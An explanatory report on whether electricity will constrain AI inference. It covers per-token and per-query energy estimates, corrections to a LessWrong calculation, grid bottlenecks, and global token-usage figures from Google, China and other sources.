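# Limits on AI inference: how much people could use, and whether energy will constrain it

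## What does it mean for energy to limit the use of AI?

Inference is the running of a trained AI model. When someone asks a chatbot a question, chips in a data centre perform inference, which uses electricity. People disagree about whether electricity will limit how much inference the world can run. In a 2025 exchange on the internet forum LessWrong, one writer argued that energy will not constrain inference, because 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, could give every American 167 tokens a second around the clock. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, about three-quarters of an English word. Another writer replied that they expected demand to be much higher than that, and energy to be a constraint.

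At 167 tokens a second, a model would write about 125 words a second, some thirty times as fast as most people read. The figure is too high for text that a model writes, as the energy needed per token will show, but the argument depends on how supply compares with the most a person could plausibly want, not on the exact number. The reply is that a person's wants have no such limit.

### Gigawatts, tokens and agents

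The LessWrong claim is stated in gigawatts, which measure power, the rate at which something uses electricity. Energy is the total used over a period of time. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt (GW) continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours of energy, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). The 10 GW in the claim would therefore come to about 88 TWh a year.

Mixing up the two units causes mistakes, because a grid can have plenty of energy over a year and too little power on a hot afternoon. In Texas, for example, 42% of the capacity on the state's main grid went unused for half the time in 2024, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Yet the grid's operator forecasts that it will not have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028.

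AI companies also use electricity for training, the process that sets a model's numerical weights before anyone can use it. They rarely publish how much of their electricity goes to training and how much to inference. In Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), Hannah Ritchie judges that inference probably uses more electricity than training. She bases this on an estimate that training Grok 4, a large model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 0.31 TWh, about 0.2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres consumed in 2025. This is weak evidence, since developers run many experiments before a final training run and many companies train models. Still, about 250 runs of that size would be needed in a year to account for half the total.

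During inference, a model reads input tokens and writes output tokens. The input consists of the user's prompt, any attached documents, and the model's earlier work on the task. Writing a token generally takes more electricity than reading one, so a count of both types isn't comparable to a count of output tokens alone.

The distinction matters most for AI agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, writing 1,000 tokens at each step and rereading everything it has already written. It will write 50,000 tokens and read about 1.2 million, though its operator can avoid some of the repeated work by storing intermediate results. A person might read only the last page. Human reading speed roughly limits how much output a chatbot user can want, but it does not limit agents, which is the best reason to take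 the LessWrong reply seriously. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, reports that video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text.

### When a limit binds

Electricity is only one of the things an AI company needs to serve more users. It also needs money, chips, the fast memory attached to those chips (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM) and a building. The building needs a grid connection, meaning the utility's approval and a physical link to the grid, and there must be enough power plants to supply it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company works out how large a data centre each of these would allow it to run next year.

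| Requirement | Data-centre capacity it would support |
|---|---|
| Money | 3.0 GW |
| Chips | 2.0 GW |
| Memory | 1.6 GW |
| Buildings | 1.8 GW |
| Grid connection | 0.8 GW |
| Generation | 5.0 GW |

The company can run 0.8 GW, the smallest number in the column. If investors double its budget, it can still run only 0.8 GW. If the utility raises the grid connection to 1.4 GW, the company can run 1.4 GW. If the utility raises it to 2.5 GW, the company can run only 1.6 GW, because it then runs out of memory. The grid connection is at first the binding constraint, meaning that loosening it alone would allow more deployment, while loosening the other limits would not.

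So a resource can be scarce and expensive without being the binding constraint, which makes it risky to infer from a shortage of power equipment that power is limiting AI. There are currently shortages throughout the AI supply chain. The IEA describes a scramble for electricity, grid connections, manufacturing capacity, chips and capital, and expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to last through at least the end of 2027. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* names advanced chip packaging, memory and power equipment as bottlenecks, and also cites slow grid connections. These can't all be the binding constraint on one project at the same time, though different ones may well bind in different places.

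Real chains are also less rigid than the table. When xAI's data centre in Memphis came online in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts (MW) from the grid. According to Works in Progress, the company then installed 422 MW of gas turbines on the site, an approach engineers call on-site generation. xAI had the chips but too small a grid connection, and it had the money to buy a substitute. A limit that one company can overcome by spending money may still stop another that has less cash or cannot get turbines.

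### Shortage, delivery and price

Someone who says that energy will limit AI may mean that the world lacks energy, that power cannot reach the right place at the right time, or that power costs too much. These are different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. A single article can shift between them. The headline of Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?* describes the problem as generating enough energy, but Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School told the magazine that the difficulty was "having reliable, firm capacity at the right place and the right time", not overall supply. Firm capacity is power that a customer can count on at any hour.

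The world is unlikely to run short of energy for the amount of AI use that forecasters expect this decade. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, two-thirds of it for purposes other than AI. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that the output of the world's solar panels will grow by about 600 TWh in 2026 alone. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast that total electricity consumption will reach 33,600 TWh in 2030, with data centres accounting for only about a tenth of the growth from 2025.

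None of this refutes the LessWrong reply, which concerned demand well beyond current forecasts. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point more carefully. It argues that energy seems a less immediate bottleneck for modest use of AI, but might be an important one if AI very quickly starts doing work on the scale of the human labour force.

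Most of the present trouble is with delivering electricity. Because data centres cluster, their share of consumption can be trivial worldwide but very large on one grid. They use more than 20% of electricity in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia, according to Our World in Data. By October 2025, developers in Texas had asked to connect 143.5 GW of data centres to a grid whose record demand was 85.9 GW, according to Works in Progress. The same source says that electricity is the main bottleneck and that America has no energy shortage. These claims are consistent because a country can have enough energy but lack the capacity to deliver it where it is needed.

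Queue figures exaggerate the problem, because developers file speculative requests and sometimes file for the same project in several places. The waiting times are harder to dismiss. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reports a median of roughly five years in the United States from an application for a grid connection to commercial operation. The title quotes a Goldman Sachs banker who works on financing digital infrastructure. A five-year wait does not establish his forecast that the bottleneck will last forever.

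Energy could still limit AI through its price. Stargate, the campus in Abilene, Texas, led by OpenAI and SoftBank, should draw 1.2 GW at its peak and cost well over $40 billion, according to Works in Progress. At peak power all year, it would use about 10.5 TWh. That would cost about $1.7 billion at the average American household rate of 16 cents a kilowatt-hour, which is more than large customers usually pay. Even at that rate, it would take more than twenty years for the electricity bills to add up to the cost of the campus. A company that has already bought the chips therefore has good reason to pay for expensive power rather than leave them idle, which partly explains the turbines in Memphis.

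Data centres may also make power too expensive for their neighbours, who can oppose new projects. Mills reports that Goldman links 76 of the 86 projects that developers cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026 directly to local opposition. The effect of data centres on household bills is less clear than the opposition suggests. The IEA's analysis "does not yet show a clear relationship" between data-centre growth and electricity prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The effect depends largely on whether a grid has spare capacity and who pays for upgrades.

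Delivery problems can also raise prices, so a high price doesn't necessarily mean that the country is running out of energy. On PJM, the largest grid in the United States, suppliers paid $14.7 billion at auction in 2025 to secure enough capacity, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. Works in Progress attributes much of that to power plants stuck in the connection queue, and gives an estimate that the bill would have been 63% lower if 30% of the waiting renewable projects had been connected.

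### Watts per person

The LessWrong claim is about what each person could have, while energy agencies publish world totals, so comparing them requires dividing average power by population. Based on IEA figures, the world consumed about 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025. Over the year's 8,760 hours, that is an average of 3,265 GW, or roughly 400 watts for each of 8.2 billion people.

| | Energy in a year | Average power | Watts per person |
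|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity use, 2025 | 28,600 TWh | 3,265 GW | about 400 |
| All data centres, 2025 | 485 TWh | 55 GW | about 7 |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 155 TWh | 18 GW | about 2 |
| All data centres, 2030 (projected) | 1,000 TWh | 114 GW | about 13 |

The watts per person are calculated from published totals rather than issued by the IEA, and the last row assumes 8.6 billion people. The 1,000 TWh comes from the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, as reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). In April the IEA had projected 950 TWh, which makes little difference here. Seven watts over a day comes to about 160 watt-hours, which is Our World in Data's figure for one minute under an electric shower.

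These numbers are less exact than they look. S&P Global's estimate for data centres in 2025, which unlike the IEA's includes cryptocurrency mining, is 788 TWh, or 11 watts per person. Some sources calculate shares of electricity generated instead of electricity consumed. Generation, which was 32,402 TWh in 2025 according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*, is larger because power plants use some of their own output and power lines lose some. Electricity use per person also varies widely around the world average. The average European accounts for about 700 watts, counting industry and offices as well as homes, and the average American for about twice that.

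The unit is still good enough to show the scale of the opening claim. Ten gigawatts shared among 300 million Americans, the number the LessWrong writer used, is 33 watts each, about fifteen times what AI-focused data centres now draw per head of world population. Supplying 33 watts to everyone on Earth would take about 2,400 TWh a year, which is about 8% of the electricity the world used in 2025 and more than double the projection for all data centres in 2030. The world could presumably generate that much, given time, but it is a substantial amount, and the reply on LessWrong asked about even higher demand.

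The IEA has already lowered its outlook to allow for bottlenecks in chips, memory and power equipment, so the projected 13 watts is closer to what it expects the supply chain to deliver and doesn't measure how much inference people will want.

How much inference 13 watts could power depends on how much energy each token takes, so this report starts there. It then covers how much inference people use now and how much one person could come to use. On the supply side, it covers how many tokens the world's chips can serve, how fast grids and power plants can grow, and whether efficiency gains will keep up with demand. Whether money, chips or electricity limits use first depends on these answers, and the report ends with what that limit means for AI safety and for forecasts of AI deployment.

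## How much electricity does a token take?

A very large model on recent chips probably uses about half a joule of electricity for each token it reads and about 3 joules for each token it writes. A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second, so a watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules. The per-token figures are estimates, because the companies that run the most popular models rarely publish how large the models are or how much energy they use. The energy per token also depends on how many people share a chip, how long their documents are and how quickly they expect an answer.

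### Reading and writing

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. To process a token, a chip multiplies the numbers that represent the token by the weights and adds up the results. That takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a fraction of the weights are used for any one token. These weights are called the model's active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but only 37 billion active ones, according to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025). At two operations per active parameter, each token takes about 74 billion operations.

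Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model processes all of its input tokens in parallel. The chip can load a weight from memory and apply it to thousands of tokens before loading the next. This keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, so prefill is limited by how fast they can compute.

In the second stage, decode, the model writes its output. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to finish one token before starting the next. For every token, the chip has to load all the active parameters again but does very little arithmetic with each, so memory speed limits how fast the model can write.

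When a chip serves a single user, memory bandwidth limits its speed far more than arithmetic does. For example, an Nvidia H200 might run a model with 100 billion active parameters, each stored in one byte. The chip can move 4.8 trillion bytes a second out of its high-bandwidth memory, so it can load the weights, and therefore write a token, at most 48 times a second. Its arithmetic units could in principle handle about 10,000 tokens a second. If the chip drew its full 700 watts, each token would take about 15 joules, and the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

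Operators avoid most of this waste by batching, or serving many users together. The chip loads a weight once and applies it to the next token of every user in the batch. With 100 users, the H200 in the example could generate up to 4,800 tokens a second. If it still drew 700 watts, each token would take about 0.15 joules instead of 15.

Real savings are smaller but still substantial. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 AI models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips and found that larger batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. Each user in a large batch waits longer for the next token, so an operator that promises fast responses has to give up some of the saving.

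Using fewer active parameters also saves energy, though less than the parameter count suggests. Chung and colleagues compared two Qwen 3 models of about the same total size. One used all 32 billion of its parameters for every token, and the other used only 3 billion of its 30 billion. The second model used about a tenth as many parameters per token but needed only 3.56 times less energy. A third model, with 22 billion active parameters out of 235 billion, needed more energy than the 32-billion model despite doing less arithmetic. The chips' memory has to hold every parameter, active or not, so the larger model had to run on more chips.

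### Why long contexts cost more

When a model processes a token, it computes intermediate results that it will need again for later tokens. It stores them in the KV (key-value) cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. The cache grows with each token the model reads or writes, and it usually shares fast memory with the weights.

Users in a batch can share the weights, but each needs a separate cache. A long context therefore raises the energy per token in two ways. The chip has to load more data for each token, and it has room for fewer users, so fewer users share the energy used to load the weights.

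Chung and colleagues measured both effects with the 32-billion-parameter model. In ordinary conversation, its answers averaged 627 tokens, one B200 could serve 512 requests at once, and each token took 0.151 joules. They then gave it harder problems with reasoning turned on, so that it wrote out long working before answering. Its answers averaged 7,035 tokens, the chip could serve only 128 requests at once, and each token took 0.312 joules. Conversation limited to 128 requests at once took 0.209 joules per token, so the smaller batch increased the energy per token by about 40%, and the longer text increased it by about another 50%. Each reasoning answer was also eleven times as long as a conversational one, so it took 23 times as much energy.

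A long input takes a lot of electricity to process, even if the answer is short. Epoch AI estimated that a query to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, would take about 2.5 Wh with an input of 10,000 tokens and almost 40 Wh with an input of 100,000. The energy grows faster than the length because a standard model compares each token with all the tokens before it. Epoch AI thought developers could almost certainly improve on this but didn't know whether OpenAI had already done so.

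Compressing the KV cache is one way to reduce the energy used per token. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should judge inference by energy per token, gathers results for models with about 65 billion parameters. A standard model took about 3.5 joules per token on an H100 serving eight requests at once. With a compressed cache, the chip could serve 24 requests at once at about 1.1 joules per token. The two results come from different studies with different software and workloads, so the threefold saving is only a rough guide.

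Long inputs also make "joules per token" an ambiguous measure. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, split the energy of a batch of requests into two parts:

total energy = fixed energy + (output tokens per request × energy per step)

The fixed part is mostly the energy used to read the input. One test used a small model with 1 billion parameters on an H200, with 16 requests at once and about 4,000 input tokens in each. Raising the output from 10 tokens per request to 512 cut the energy per output token from 7.46 joules to 0.72, but increased the total energy from 1,190 joules to 5,930. The longer answers look ten times more efficient only because the energy used to read the input is divided among more output tokens.

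The two totals also allow a rough estimate for each stage. Each additional output token took about 0.6 joules, more than 30 times as much as an input token, which took less than 0.02. The ratio would probably be much lower for a commercial service, because it would run far more than 16 requests at once.

Batching helps much less when most of the energy goes into reading the input (prefill), because that step already keeps the arithmetic units busy. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that, with 10 output tokens per request, a batch of 16 cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.31 for inputs of about 500 tokens, but only 1.17 for inputs of about 4,000.

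How a company runs a model can affect the energy used per token more than the model's size does. Even at its most efficient, the 1-billion-parameter model in this test used nearly five times as much energy per token as a 32-billion-parameter model that Chung and colleagues measured. The larger model ran in much larger batches on a newer chip.

### Correcting the LessWrong calculation

The LessWrong claim that 10 GW could give every American 167 tokens a second assumes a model with 1 trillion active parameters running on Nvidia's GB300 chip. Each token takes 2 trillion operations. The chip draws 1,400 watts and can perform 14,000 trillion operations a second at its lowest precision, four bits per number. At that speed, each operation uses a ten-trillionth of a joule, so each token uses 0.2 joules. Split among 300 million people, 10 GW is 33 watts each, enough for 167 tokens a second.

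The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only the chip and assumes the chip runs at its theoretical peak. A reply in the same exchange made several corrections.

The first was to count the whole data centre. A rack of 72 GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1,950 watts per chip, including the rack's other equipment. Cooling, networking and electrical losses outside the rack multiply this by about 1.3, to roughly 2,500 watts. The Stargate campus in Abilene matches this estimate, needing about 1 GW for 400,000 chips, or 2,500 watts each.

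The second was to allow for chips running below their peak. The reply assumed that a GB300 reading input achieves 60% of a peak of 15,000 trillion operations a second, a slightly higher peak than in the original claim. That is enough to read 4,500 tokens a second, so at 2,500 watts each input token takes 0.56 joules.

The reply's last step was to separate the energy for reading tokens from the energy for writing them. As a rule of thumb, a chip writes about five times fewer tokens a second than it reads, because memory speed limits it to 5–15% of its peak arithmetic speed when writing. At 900 tokens a second, each output token takes about 2.8 joules. The factor of five is the least certain number in the calculation. It matches the usual ratio of output to input token prices, but companies don't have to set prices in proportion to energy.

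The reply also appears to use the actual American population, about 345 million, instead of 300 million. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the calculation | Joules per token | Tokens per second for each American |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 0.20 | 167 |
| 345 million people | 0.20 | 145 |
| Whole data centre | 0.33 | 87 |
| 60% of peak speed (input tokens) | 0.56 | 52 |
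| Writing instead of reading (output tokens) | 2.8 | 10 |

Ten gigawatts could therefore give each American about 52 input tokens or 10 output tokens a second, but not both at once. Ten tokens is seven or eight words, so the output would arrive nearly twice as fast as most people read, day and night. The original conclusion still holds after the corrections for a person reading a chatbot's answers.

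It looks much weaker for agents. The example agent in the previous section wrote 50,000 tokens and read about 1.2 million. At the corrected rates, the writing would take about 40 Wh and the reading about 190 Wh. Ten gigawatts gives each American about 700 Wh a day, enough for three such tasks. An agent's electricity use depends heavily on whether its operator keeps the KV cache between steps. If that avoided all the rereading, the same 700 Wh would cover about 18 tasks.

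The assumed model size matters as much as any of the corrections. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-4o has about 100 billion active parameters, and called this guess pessimistic. A model of that size would take about 0.28 joules per output token on the same chips, so 10 GW could give each American about 100 output tokens a second. The original figure was 167, for a model ten times as large.

Measurements provide a rough check on the 2.8 joules. Chung and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model that used 0.151 to 0.312 joules per token. If energy use scales in proportion to active parameters, a model with 1 trillion of them would use 5 to 10 joules per token. These figures cover only the graphics processing units (GPUs), the main AI chips, which account for 50% to 70% of a data centre's power. Including the rest of the data centre's power raises the estimate to 7 to 20 joules.

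The researchers stored each weight in 16 bits, while the LessWrong calculation assumes 4. If energy fell in proportion to the number of bits, the range would be 2 to 5 joules, which includes the corrected figure. But the savings can be much smaller. When Chung and colleagues compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models, the 8-bit versions used a median of only 11% less energy in batches of 65 to 256 requests, and more energy in very small batches. So for a model this large, 2.8 joules is more likely too low than too high.

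### What the published figures count

Most published figures are for a query, not a token. Google says the median text prompt to its Gemini models uses 0.24 Wh. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. The two numbers may not be comparable, because Google specified a median and published its method, while Altman gave his figure in a blog post. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie gives Altman's figure little weight because no report or methodology supports it.

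Epoch AI reached a similar number, 0.3 Wh, without data from OpenAI. It assumed that GPT-4o writes 500 tokens, or about 400 words, for a typical query. With 100 billion active parameters, that takes 100 trillion operations. An H100 can perform 989 trillion a second at 16-bit precision, but Epoch AI assumed that it achieves only 10% of this, so the query occupies one chip for about a second. The chip and its share of the data centre's other equipment draw about 1,050 watts, so the query uses about 1,050 joules, or 0.3 Wh.

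The 10% is the least certain step, but the prices of open models support it somewhat. Many companies sell access to Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose size is public. Epoch AI calculated that the computing for a million tokens would cost about 22 cents if the chips ran at their peak, whereas companies charged an average of $3.50 for a million output tokens. The companies were therefore achieving about 6% of peak if they made no profit, and more if they did.

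Epoch AI's result is a tenth of the 3 Wh per query that journalists and researchers had often quoted. Alex de Vries made that older estimate in 2023. It assumed less efficient chips and, more importantly, longer queries, with 4,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens each. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the length of a query rather than the energy per token.

*Energy Use of AI Inference*, by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, estimated a median of 0.34 Wh per query for models with more than 200 billion parameters, with half of all queries falling between 0.18 and 0.67 Wh. For queries with 15 times as many tokens, as when a model reasons at length, the estimated median was 4.32 Wh, about 13 times as high. The version later published in *Joule*, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, lowered the first median to 0.31 Wh.

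A newer estimate, from Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, published by Epoch AI, is about 0.6 Wh for the response to a 100-word message to a free chatbot. It is higher because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so it is not evidence that inference now takes more energy. The Google and OpenAI figures date from 2025, and according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), both are probably out of date already because the energy per query has kept falling.

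| Source | Wh per query | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.24 | Median Gemini text prompt, from Google's own systems |
| Altman | 0.34 | "Average" ChatGPT query, with no published method |
| Epoch AI | 0.3 | Calculation for GPT-4o with 500 output tokens, whole data centre |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 | Modelled median for large models, including data-centre overheads |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 4.32 | Modelled median with 15 times as many tokens |
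| Ostrovsky | 0.6 | 100-word message to a free chatbot, with a share of development energy |
| Chung and colleagues | 0.03 | Measured conversation with a 32-billion model, GPUs only |
| Chung and colleagues | 0.6 | Measured reasoning with the same model, GPUs only |

For short text queries, the estimates that cover a whole data centre agree within a factor of three. This is reasonably good evidence that an ordinary question to a chatbot takes a few tenths of a watt-hour. It is much weaker evidence about total consumption, and an ordinary question is the wrong starting point for estimating that.

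### Why the median misleads

The total energy used by all queries is the number of queries multiplied by the mean energy per query. A few very demanding queries can raise that mean far above the median, so using the median could greatly underestimate the total.

*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) estimates how large the difference is. For each request, Garland and Heneghan calculate how long a group of H200 chips would need to process the input and output tokens, then multiply that time by the power that the chips and the rest of the data centre draw. They simulated six kinds of task, from general chat to deep problem solving, on four model designs based on large open models.

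The median request in their simulation takes 0.297 Wh, close to the published figures, but the mean is 0.797 Wh. A hundred requests would therefore take about 80 Wh, not the 30 Wh you would get by multiplying the median by 100. The 10% of requests that use the most energy account for 57.8% of the electricity, and the top 1% for 22.6%. A general chat request takes an average of 0.26 Wh, compared with 1.6 Wh for reasoning and 5.5 Wh for deep problem solving.

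They then applied the model to Australian universities, where counting only the prompts that users see adds a second error to the first. Some prompts start an agent or another automated process, which sends further requests that the user never sees. Each visible prompt currently leads to about 1.13 requests on average. In the model, multiplying the median by the number of all requests gives only about 33% of the electricity used. Multiplying it by the number of visible prompts gives an even lower estimate, and the model's actual total is about 3.4 times as high.

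In a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents, the underestimate grows to a factor of about 15. Each visible prompt leads to 2.17 requests, and agents use about 78% of the electricity. Multiplying all requests by the mean of 0.797 Wh would still account for only 39% of the total, because agents give the model far more text to read than people do. Garland and Heneghan held chip and software efficiency constant in this scenario, so its electricity totals are not forecasts.

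The exact factors are uncertain because Garland and Heneghan assumed the mix of tasks and the shape of the distributions from which they drew the length of each request. A different mix would give a different mean. The part of the model that predicts how fast chips process tokens has better support. They compared it with 13 published measurements that they hadn't used to calibrate it, and 12 of its predictions were within a factor of two of the measured values.

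In the Microsoft study, Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a service with a billion queries a day would use 0.8 GWh a day, or 0.8 Wh per query, which is more than twice their median. This agrees with Garland and Heneghan's mean, but the two estimates aren't fully independent, because Garland and Heneghan took several of their assumptions about power and overheads from the Microsoft study. If 10% of the queries were long, daily use would rise to 1.8 GWh, and the long queries would account for about 60% of it, assuming each of the others used as much electricity as before.

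The IEA puts an agentic task with reasoning at about 50 Wh, compared with 0.05 to 0.31 Wh for a simple text query, depending on the model. The text figures come from benchmark tests of open models. The agentic figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate, which the agency made by scaling up benchmark measurements to a task with four to six successive requests. All of these figures cover only the GPUs. Ritchie suggests that the total for the data centre could be up to twice as high, or about 100 Wh for the agentic task.

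Generating video can take just as much energy. Chung and colleagues found that one video took between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules, or about 7 to 320 Wh, again counting only the GPUs. The amount depended on the resolution, the number of frames and the size of the model.

Generating text for people to read takes little electricity by comparison. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) says the electricity data centres use today could generate more simple text than all the world's adults could read in a year.

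Ritchie calculates that a heavy user who gives an agent four tasks an hour for six hours a day, at 100 Wh each, would use 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 7% of the average American's electricity. Averaged over the day, that is 100 watts, more than three times the share that each American would get from the 10 GW in the LessWrong claim. The result depends on the assumed 100 Wh per task. At 10 Wh, the same person would need 10 watts, and 10 GW would be more than enough for every American to do the same.

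## How much AI inference do people use now?

In early 2026, AI services processed roughly 53,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth, counting both input and output. By the middle of the year, the figure may have passed 100,000. Most of these tokens are input, and usage varies enormously between users.

### What the companies count

Google's monthly total rose from 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024 to about 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 3,200 trillion in May 2026, according to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in *I/O 2026* (2026). The latest figure is about 1.2 billion tokens a second, and very likely includes both input and output, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* If Google's models process eight input tokens for each output token, they generate about 130 million output tokens a second.

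The total grew about fiftyfold in the first of those years and sevenfold in the second. By July 2025 the total had already doubled to 980 trillion, according to a company statement quoted in *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* (Tunguz, 2025). From then until May 2026 it grew at a rate of only about fourfold a year.

Google also reports how many tokens outside developers use through its API (application programming interface), which lets their software call its models directly. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) put the figure at 7 billion a minute. Pichai put it at 19 billion in May 2026, about a quarter of Google's total at the time, and it reached 32 billion in October, according to ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026).

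Epoch AI cites an estimate by Exponential View, a research group that studies the AI economy, that all providers worldwide processed 40 quadrillion tokens in one quarter, apparently the first quarter of 2026. That is about 5 billion tokens a second, or 53,000 a day for each of 8.2 billion people. If there are eight input tokens for every output token, the average person's daily share is about 47,000 input tokens and 5,900 output tokens. At 25 to one, which is typical of coding agents, the output would be about 2,000.

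Exponential View has since published a higher estimate. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, which summarises its report, gives over 30 quadrillion tokens a month in mid-2026, or about 120,000 per person per day. That is 14 times as many as a year earlier. For both this estimate and the earlier one to be right, use would have had to more than double in about four months, which is consistent with growth of 14 times a year.

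Chinese figures make the world total harder to trust. Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, put China's average use in June 2026 at about 500 trillion tokens a day. That would be half of Exponential View's mid-2026 world total, and more than the whole world used a few months earlier.

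The institute also says that June's use was nearly four times December's, which implies about 130 trillion tokens a day in December. China's National Data Administration counted 140 trillion a day in March, according to Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026). The two bodies probably count different things, because otherwise use would have barely risen from December to March and then more than tripled by June. A third estimate, from the China Telecom Research Institute, is 100 quadrillion tokens for all of 2026, as The Standard's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026* (2026) reports. At June's rate, the second half of the year alone would reach 92 quadrillion.

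Much of the detail about how developers use AI comes from OpenRouter, a service that routes their requests to more than 300 models. *State of AI*, published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reports that OpenRouter's traffic grew from about 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion by mid-2025, and then to over 1 trillion a day. Activant Capital, another investment firm, puts OpenRouter at 5–10% of the world's tokens, which can't be right if the other totals are even roughly correct. Activant also reports that Fireworks, which runs models for other companies, claims 25 trillion tokens a day, about nine times OpenRouter's volume. That would put OpenRouter at about 2.8 trillion a day. Even if that were only 5% of the world total, the world would use 56 trillion a day, about half of what Google alone processes.

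| Count | Date | Trillion tokens a day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May 2024 | 0.3 | All of Google's services |
| Google | May 2025 | 16 | All of Google's services |
| Google | May 2026 | 105 | All of Google's services |
| OpenAI's API | October 2025 | 8.6 | Developers' use, without ChatGPT |
| OpenRouter | Late 2025 | Over 1 | Requests passed to other providers |
| China | June 2026 | 500 | All use in China |
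| World | Early 2026 | 440 | Exponential View's estimate |
| World | Mid-2026 | About 1,000 | Exponential View's later estimate |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some tokens twice. For example, when OpenRouter passes a request to one of Google's models, both companies may count the same tokens.

Epoch AI summarises the growth in tokens as about tenfold a year. That is a fair round number, since estimates range from between four and five times for Google's API to 14 times for Exponential View's world total. According to The Business Engineer, total tokens grew about 39-fold between January 2025 and April 2026, while output grew about 30-fold, because more of the growth was in input and in the reasoning that models write before they answer. Falling prices have encouraged use, but they can't explain all of the growth, because use in China rose even though the average price there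 nearly doubled between the second half of 2025 and 2026.

### From 125 tokens a day to 53,000

*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimated that the world used about a trillion tokens a day in mid-2024, or 125 per person, which is about a paragraph of text. The per-person average for early 2026 is more than 400 times as high.

Part of the gap may arise because the estimates count different things. Litowitz and colleagues based theirs on a mixture of evidence. OpenAI said in February 2024 that it was generating about 100 billion words a day. That figure covers only output, while Google's totals include input. If the 125 tokens are all output, the comparable figure for early 2026 is about 5,900 output tokens. Use would then have grown 47-fold, and the change in definition would account for the remaining factor of nine. If the 125 tokens include input, growth accounts for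 the whole gap.

Google's total suggests that growth accounts for most of the difference. If the total rose at a steady rate after July 2025, it was about 230 times as high in February 2026 as in May 2024. If worldwide use grew as much, differences in definition and errors in the estimates would account for only a factor of about two. Google's total may have grown faster than other companies' because Google was adding AI to Search during this period. But China's count grew even faster, from roughly 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026).

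The figure of 125 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. In May 2024, Google alone was processing about 40 tokens a day for each person in the world. OpenAI's models generated another 16 a day per person in February, not counting input tokens.

### A token budget from electricity

Litowitz and colleagues compared this demand with a token budget, the number of tokens that a given amount of electricity could produce. They assumed 0.0005 Wh, or 1.8 joules, per token. AI used between 53 and 76 TWh of electricity in the United States in 2024, and they took the middle of that range:

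65 TWh ÷ 0.0005 Wh per token = 130 quadrillion tokens a year

Divided among 8 billion people, that is 44,500 tokens each per day. For 2028, they used the upper end of a projected 165 to 326 TWh, which gives each person 225,000 tokens a day, or about 169,000 words. They compare this to a novel a day.

Dividing American electricity among the world's population makes the budget too low, because the United States has only an estimated 50–60% of the world's AI computing. But the budget also assumes that all of the electricity goes to inference, which makes it too high. Litowitz and colleagues note that training takes 30–40%, and subtracting that would reduce the 2024 budget to 27,000–31,000 tokens.

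The energy per token matters more than either. The 1.8-joule figure falls within a range of 0.36 to 7.2 joules per output token, depending on model size. Across that range, the 2024 budget could be from 11,000 to 222,000 tokens per person per day.

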